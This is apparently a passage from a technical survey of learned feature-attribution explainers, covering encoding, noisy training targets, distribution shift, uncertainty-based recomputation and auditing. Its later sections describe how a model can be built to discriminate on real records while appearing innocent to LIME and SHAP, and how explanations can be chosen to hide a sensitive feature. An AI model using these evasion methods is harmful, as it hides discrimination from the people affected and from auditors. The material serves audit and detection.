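EVAL-X can be wrong too. Puli and colleagues describe an example in which the label depends on two bits and two other features are pure noise. If an EVAL-X network has wrongly learned to answer 1 whenever it sees only the first noise feature and 0 whenever it sees only the second, an explainer can get a perfect score by picking whichever noise feature makes the network answer with the correct label. The proof of weak detection doesn't cover this case because it assumes the network's probabilities are correct.

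### Replacing blanks with random values

*Hide&Seek* (2026) tries to prevent encoding during training instead of detecting it afterwards. Like LEX, it fills the gaps with random values from the data, so the predictor can't tell which features are real. To keep the training smooth, it replaces a proportion of each feature,

$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat{x}_j,$$

where *m<sub>j</sub>* is between 0 and 1 and *x̂<sub>j</sub>* is the random value. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows during training.

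On the three switching data sets from Yoon's experiments, Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, and 3% to 4% of its selections were irrelevant. REAL-X found 88% to 98%, and 4% to 15% of its selections were irrelevant. Both selected the switch almost every time. Hide&Seek took five seconds, REAL-X a little over a minute and INVASE more than an hour. When these tasks used strongly correlated features from credit card records, however, 28% to 39% of Hide&Seek's selections were irrelevant.

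Random filling hides which features the explainer kept, which defeats a code made of positions, but it still allows encoding by prediction. This is true even in the paper's idealised version, in which the mask is all or nothing and the random values fit the visible ones. The paper says leakage is impossible there because the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as real ones, but their relationship to the prediction can still change. Suppose the explainer keeps the first bit, *a*, when it agrees with the model's prediction and otherwise keeps nothing, and the procedure fills every gap with a fair coin flip. The predictor receives three fair, independent bits, as in the real data. But the first bit now agrees with the prediction 87.5% of the time instead of 75%, because the explainer has removed the cases where it disagreed. When the first bit is 1, label 1 has a probability of 0.8 instead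 of 0.7, and a jointly trained predictor can learn this.

### Should a useless explanation outrank an informative one?

Strong detection requires that "always *c*" score higher than the switching selection. But *c* alone gives no information about the label, while the bit shown by the switching selection lets a reader guess the label correctly 90% of the time.

In Jethani and colleagues' troponin example, the encoding explanation shows each patient's relevant test without the troponin level that made it relevant. A constant explanation might show every patient's height instead. A doctor treating one patient would surely prefer the relevant test, but the encoding explanation could mislead a researcher trying to learn what determines mortality, because the missing troponin level looks irrelevant. Height would teach the researcher nothing either, but it wouldn't suggest a false rule.

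A single total hides this trade-off, so EVAL-X and the encoding term should be reported separately. If an explanation scores well on EVAL-X but badly on the encoding term, the obvious next step is to allow it another feature. In the three-bit example, allowing one more bit replaces the switching selection with the non-encoding pair and raises EVAL-X from −0.44 to −0.33.

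## Errors on single inputs and deliberate deception

Encoding is a flaw in an explainer's objective. An explainer with a sound objective can still be wrong about a particular input, because it is a neural network whose weights nobody can read. Its users therefore rely on a second black box in addition to the classifier.

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that calls a pizza better than most chain pizza but "not amazing on the cheese". The classifier labelled the review negative. A slow, accurate method traced this to "not amazing", but the learned explainer marked "Better than" instead. Someone who read only that explanation would think the classifier had mistaken praise for criticism.

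### Where the errors come from

An explainer may give a wrong explanation for an input because it is too simple, because it was trained too briefly or on noisy targets, or because the input is unlike those it was trained on.

The three-bit example shows what happens when the explainer is too simple. Suppose it is a single linear layer trained to output Shapley values for label 1. The correct score for *a* = 1 is 0.3 when *c* = 1 and 0.1 when *c* = 0, but a linear layer can't make the score for one bit depend on another. The best it can do is output 0.2 for *a* = 1 and −0.2 for *a* = 0, do the same for *b*, and always give *c* zero. Its average squared error is then a third of what it would be if it output zero for everything, but *c* still gets no credit, however long the layer is trained.

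When an explainer's output differs from a reference, the error may be in the reference. Li and colleagues studied a model trained to describe in words what another model's internal features respond to, and examined 100 of its outputs that scored zero. About 27% were clear errors by the explainer. About 44% were due to poor reference descriptions, and the rest came from mistakes in the automatic scoring or from features that were active too rarely to describe.

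A strange explanation can also be correct. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, extended FastSHAP's training to networks that simulate physical processes. When a steady flow carries a substance, the amount at any point should depend only on the place the flow came from. Their explainer marked that place, but it gave its highest score to the point itself. They traced this to a fault in the simulation network, which passes each point's starting value straight to its output.

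### Training on noisy estimates

Covert and colleagues call their method of training on quick, unbiased estimates stochastic amortization. A short formula separates the effects of noise and bias. Let *t* be the true score of a feature and *g* the explainer's output. If the estimates are wrong by *B* on average and vary around their mean with variance *N*, the expected squared error against them is

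$$(g-t-B)^2+N.$$

The explainer can't change *N*, so the loss is smallest when *g* = *t* + *B*, which is the true score only if *B* is zero.

The formula also shows why the training loss is a poor measure of accuracy. With unbiased estimates, a loss of 0.05 could come from a perfect explainer and a noise variance of 0.05, or from a noise variance of 0.01 and a typical error of 0.2.

Covert and colleagues also prove a limit on how much noise can slow the training of a linear explainer. The excess loss after *T* steps is at most a constant divided by *T* + 1, and the constant grows with the noise variance. When noise accounts for most of that constant, doubling the variance roughly doubles the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. They expect deep networks to behave similarly but have not proved it.

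They tested the method on Imagenette photographs divided into 196 patches. Each training image had one set of scores, which Kernel SHAP had estimated from as few as 512 random subsets of patches, so the explainer had to average out the noise across similar images. For 100 images, they compared its output with nearly exact scores from a million subsets. An explainer trained on the 512-subset estimates was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 20,000 subsets.

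Training added little computation. Fifty passes through the training images took as much computation as evaluating about 183 more subsets per image. Covert and colleagues found that, with the same total computation, the learned explainer was more accurate than separate calculations for collections of between 250 and 10,000 images. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP at equal computation, so its main advantage over FastSHAP is simplicity.

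The savings can be much harder to achieve elsewhere. In the physical simulations of Stiller and colleagues, training an explainer produced a net saving only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the process and the method the explainer replaced. They add that few people outside industry need so many explanations before the model changes.

Covert and colleagues got a very different result when they trained explainers on scores from SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator. SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators they tried, but explainers trained on its scores were less accurate than the scores themselves. Averaging over many examples removes noise but not bias, so a noisy unbiased estimate can be a better training target than a biased one with lower error.

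### Good averages and bad explanations

Squared error gives most weight to inputs with large scores. Suppose one review in ten has scores ten times as large as the rest. An explainer that is perfect on those reviews and outputs zeros for the others removes 92% of the squared error, but nine out of ten users get an explanation that is all zeros.

Covert and colleagues ran into this problem with Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but weight all subsets equally. Most images had small Banzhaf values and a few had large ones. The trained explainer had a lower squared error than its noisy targets, yet it ranked the patches within each image less accurately than the targets did. Scaling every image's targets to the same length improved the ranking and made the squared error worse. The same happened with LIME. Shapley values caused less trouble, partly because they must add up to the change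 in the model's output, which keeps their scale more consistent.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, avoid averages for a related reason. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model in a region around the input, and measure how often the two disagree there. The average disagreement is 1% if every explanation disagrees with the model 1% of the time, but also if 2% of explanations disagree half the time and the rest never do. They therefore measure the share of explanations whose disagreement exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 10%, that share is zero in the first case and 2% in the second.

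Reporting the spread of results also helps. For a yes-or-no question about airflow around a cylinder, Stiller and colleagues' explanations had a median correlation of 0.93 with the reference values, but a quarter of them fell below about 0.77. The test covered only three points in each of ten simulations, which is too few to show how bad the rare failures are.

### Inputs unlike the training data

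An explainer can also become less accurate after its release if its inputs change. Suppose it is badly wrong on 1% of inputs. If these later make up 20%, bad explanations become twenty times as common, even if the classifier handles those inputs well. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a general version of this for any simplified model that stands in for a complex one. If the simplified model is wrong in some rare region, a modest shift towards that region exposes the error while the complex model performs as well as before.

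With conditional averaging, the correct explanation changes with the data. In the three-bit example, label 1 has a probability of 0.7 when only *a* = 1 is known. If the data shift so that *c* = 1 in 90% of cases, the correct probability rises to 0.86, even though the black-box model hasn't changed. A surrogate trained on the old data, and any check that uses it, still gives 0.7.

Covert and colleagues found that their explainer worked well on new images, but those images came from the same collection as its training images. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a different kind of explainer under a real shift in the data. This kind breaks a network's internal activations down into a dictionary of simpler features. In a small network, the fidelity of a fixed explainer fell steadily as the inputs moved away from its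 training data, while a version that adapted to the new data lost almost no fidelity. Explainers that score input features may well behave the same way, but this experiment didn't include them.

ExplainerPFN (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) is a more extreme case, trained entirely on synthetic tables. It estimates Shapley values for a new table from the inputs and the model's predictions, without running the model. On 11 real data sets, its correlation with the exact values for a forest of decision trees ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, and it tended to do worse with more features. A general-purpose network for tables did better on seven of the 11 when given just ten exact explanations of the actual model, so a few explanations of the right model can help more than extensive training on other models.

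### Recomputing the doubtful explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' remedy is to find the inputs the explainer probably gets wrong and use more computation on them. They rate each input in one of two ways.

Deep uncertainty trains 20 explainers from different random starting points and measures how much their scores vary. Like CXPlain's bootstrap ensembles, it can't detect an error that all the explainers share. Learned uncertainty trains another network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate of the Shapley values. This method can detect shared errors, but the difference includes the noise in the estimate, so the network may also flag inputs where the estimate is noisy but the explainer is accurate. The network also learns from the explainer's own training inputs, where the explainer's errors are probably smaller than on other inputs.

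The table gives the explainer's mean squared error for all inputs and for the half with the lowest uncertainty. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Data set | All inputs | More certain half | Less certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

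The ratings separate good explanations from bad ones well on the census and toxic-text data, but much less well on news.

For each doubtful input, a slower method then samples a new estimate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't discard the explainer's output. They combine the two as

$$w\,\phi_{\text{fast}}+(1-w)\,\phi_{\text{slow}},$$

where the weight *w* depends on the uncertainty rating. They group inputs with similar ratings and choose the *w* that brings each group closest to a separate sampled estimate. Suppose the explainer's squared error is 0.04 and the slow estimate is unbiased with a variance of 0.01. The best *w* is 0.2, and the expected squared error falls to 0.008, lower than either method achieves alone.

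On toxic text and news, the sampled estimates were less accurate than the explainer. Using them in place of the explainer's output made the results worse, but combining them with that output gave better results than the explainer alone.

On restaurant reviews, recomputing 20% of the explanations raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.2 to more than 0.3. The worst 4% of explanations then matched the reference better than the worst 10% had before. The slow method averages over 12 random joining orders, so a review of 100 tokens takes 1,201 model evaluations. Recomputing one review in five reduces the average to about 241 per review, which is still far more than a single pass. In a word-removal test, the results came close to the reference method's only when 60% of the explanations were recomputed.

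A correlation of 0.3 is still low, although part of the gap may come from errors in the reference scores. Kernel SHAP computed these with around 8,000 evaluations per review, and Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.63 between two runs of about that size on restaurant reviews. If the errors in two such runs are independent, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.8 with either run. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested only Shapley values, on tables and text.

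### Models built to look harmless

The errors described so far are accidental, but a company with a discriminatory model may want its explanations to be wrong. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can be designed to cause such errors.

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, which are often easy to distinguish from real records. A model can therefore be built to discriminate on real records but not on altered ones. Slack and colleagues built such models for data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. On real records, the models' decisions depended only on race or, for the loans, only on gender. Slack and colleagues report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case. The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues used to inflate fidelity scores also relies on distinguishing altered inputs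 from real ones.

This result concerns LIME and SHAP. Whether it carries over to a learned explainer should depend on where the training signal comes from. CXPlain, and explainers that imitate LIME or Kernel SHAP, learn from the model's outputs on altered inputs. If those outputs are misleading during training, the explainer will learn to give misleading explanations. FastSHAP's surrogate learns from the model's outputs on complete, real inputs, so innocent behaviour on altered inputs does not affect it. If the model's decisions depend only on race, the surrogate can predict them from race, and the explanation will attribute them to race. This is an argument from the design of the methods, not an experimental result.

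A surrogate also gives a dishonest owner an excuse when an explanation credits race. Because the surrogate removes features by conditional averaging, the owner can say that race gets credit only because it correlates with income.

A model that wasn't built to deceive can also give unreliable probabilities on altered inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proposes adjusting the probabilities to make them more reliable on these inputs. This could prevent accidental distortions, but an owner who wants to deceive has no reason to make the adjustment.

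### Explanations chosen to look fair

A company that supplies its own explanations can deceive people without tampering with the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a firm that screens job applications and adjusts its explanations to make its hiring look fair.

Suppose *c* in the three-bit example records an applicant's sex. For the input (1, 0, 1), the Shapley values are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. An explainer trained to keep the score for sex low could output 0.4, 0 and 0 instead. These scores have the correct total, so an applicant who added them up would find nothing wrong.

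The company could also get a convenient result from a standard method. L2X can omit sex from every explanation without losing accuracy, because its choice between *a* and *b* encodes *c*. If the data record women as 0, replacing removed features with zeros gives sex a score of exactly zero in every woman's explanation. Either result can also occur by accident, which makes intent hard to prove.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that the applicants may need an impossible amount of data to expose this, even if they pool their decisions and explanations. They can check a rule only against people whose records fall within its region, so the number of records they need is inversely proportional to the share of the data in that region. With many features, this share can be tiny. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions. Any linear rule for a point on the outer sphere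 is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the data, which is less than one record in a billion with 20 features.

The analysis covers LIME and gradient methods but not Shapley values, which don't define a rule for a region. Shapley values are hardly better for outsiders, though. Fonseca and Stoyanovich point out that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. If postcode matches race perfectly in the data, a model that uses race and one that uses postcode make the same decision about everyone, so nobody can tell them apart from their decisions alone.

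### What checks can catch

The simplest check compares the explainer with a slow method on inputs held out from training. It can reveal an explainer that is too simple or was trained too little, but it easily misses rare errors. If 1% of explanations are badly wrong, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 contains none 5% of the time. The check also misses errors that the slow method shares, and errors on kinds of input that appear only later.

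Exact values make a stronger reference. A table with 12 features has 4,096 subsets, few enough to evaluate for a sample of records. For neural networks with more features, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each score and tightens them until they meet. This is a first step towards larger inputs, but an image with 196 patches is probably still far too large. Exact values would expose the false scores of 0.4, 0 and 0. If the calculation uses altered inputs, though, they wouldn't reveal that a model behaves innocently only on such inputs, because they would accurately describe that innocent behaviour.

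An independent evaluator can train its own surrogate on real records and the model's outputs. This avoids altered inputs and would reveal many private codes between explainer and predictor. But small differences in the surrogate's scores are unreliable, and an explanation that encodes can still outscore one that doesn't. The evaluator must also be sure that the outputs come from the model in use. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need access to more than the model's decisions and explanations.

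Some tests for discrimination need no explanations. The models that Slack and colleagues built decided by race or gender alone, so comparing decisions across groups would have exposed them. An auditor who can run the model can also change only an applicant's sex. This usually produces a realistic record, which a model designed to hide its bias during tests could not easily detect. In the three-bit example, changing sex reverses the more likely label for half of all applicants, including those whose explanations give sex a score of zero.
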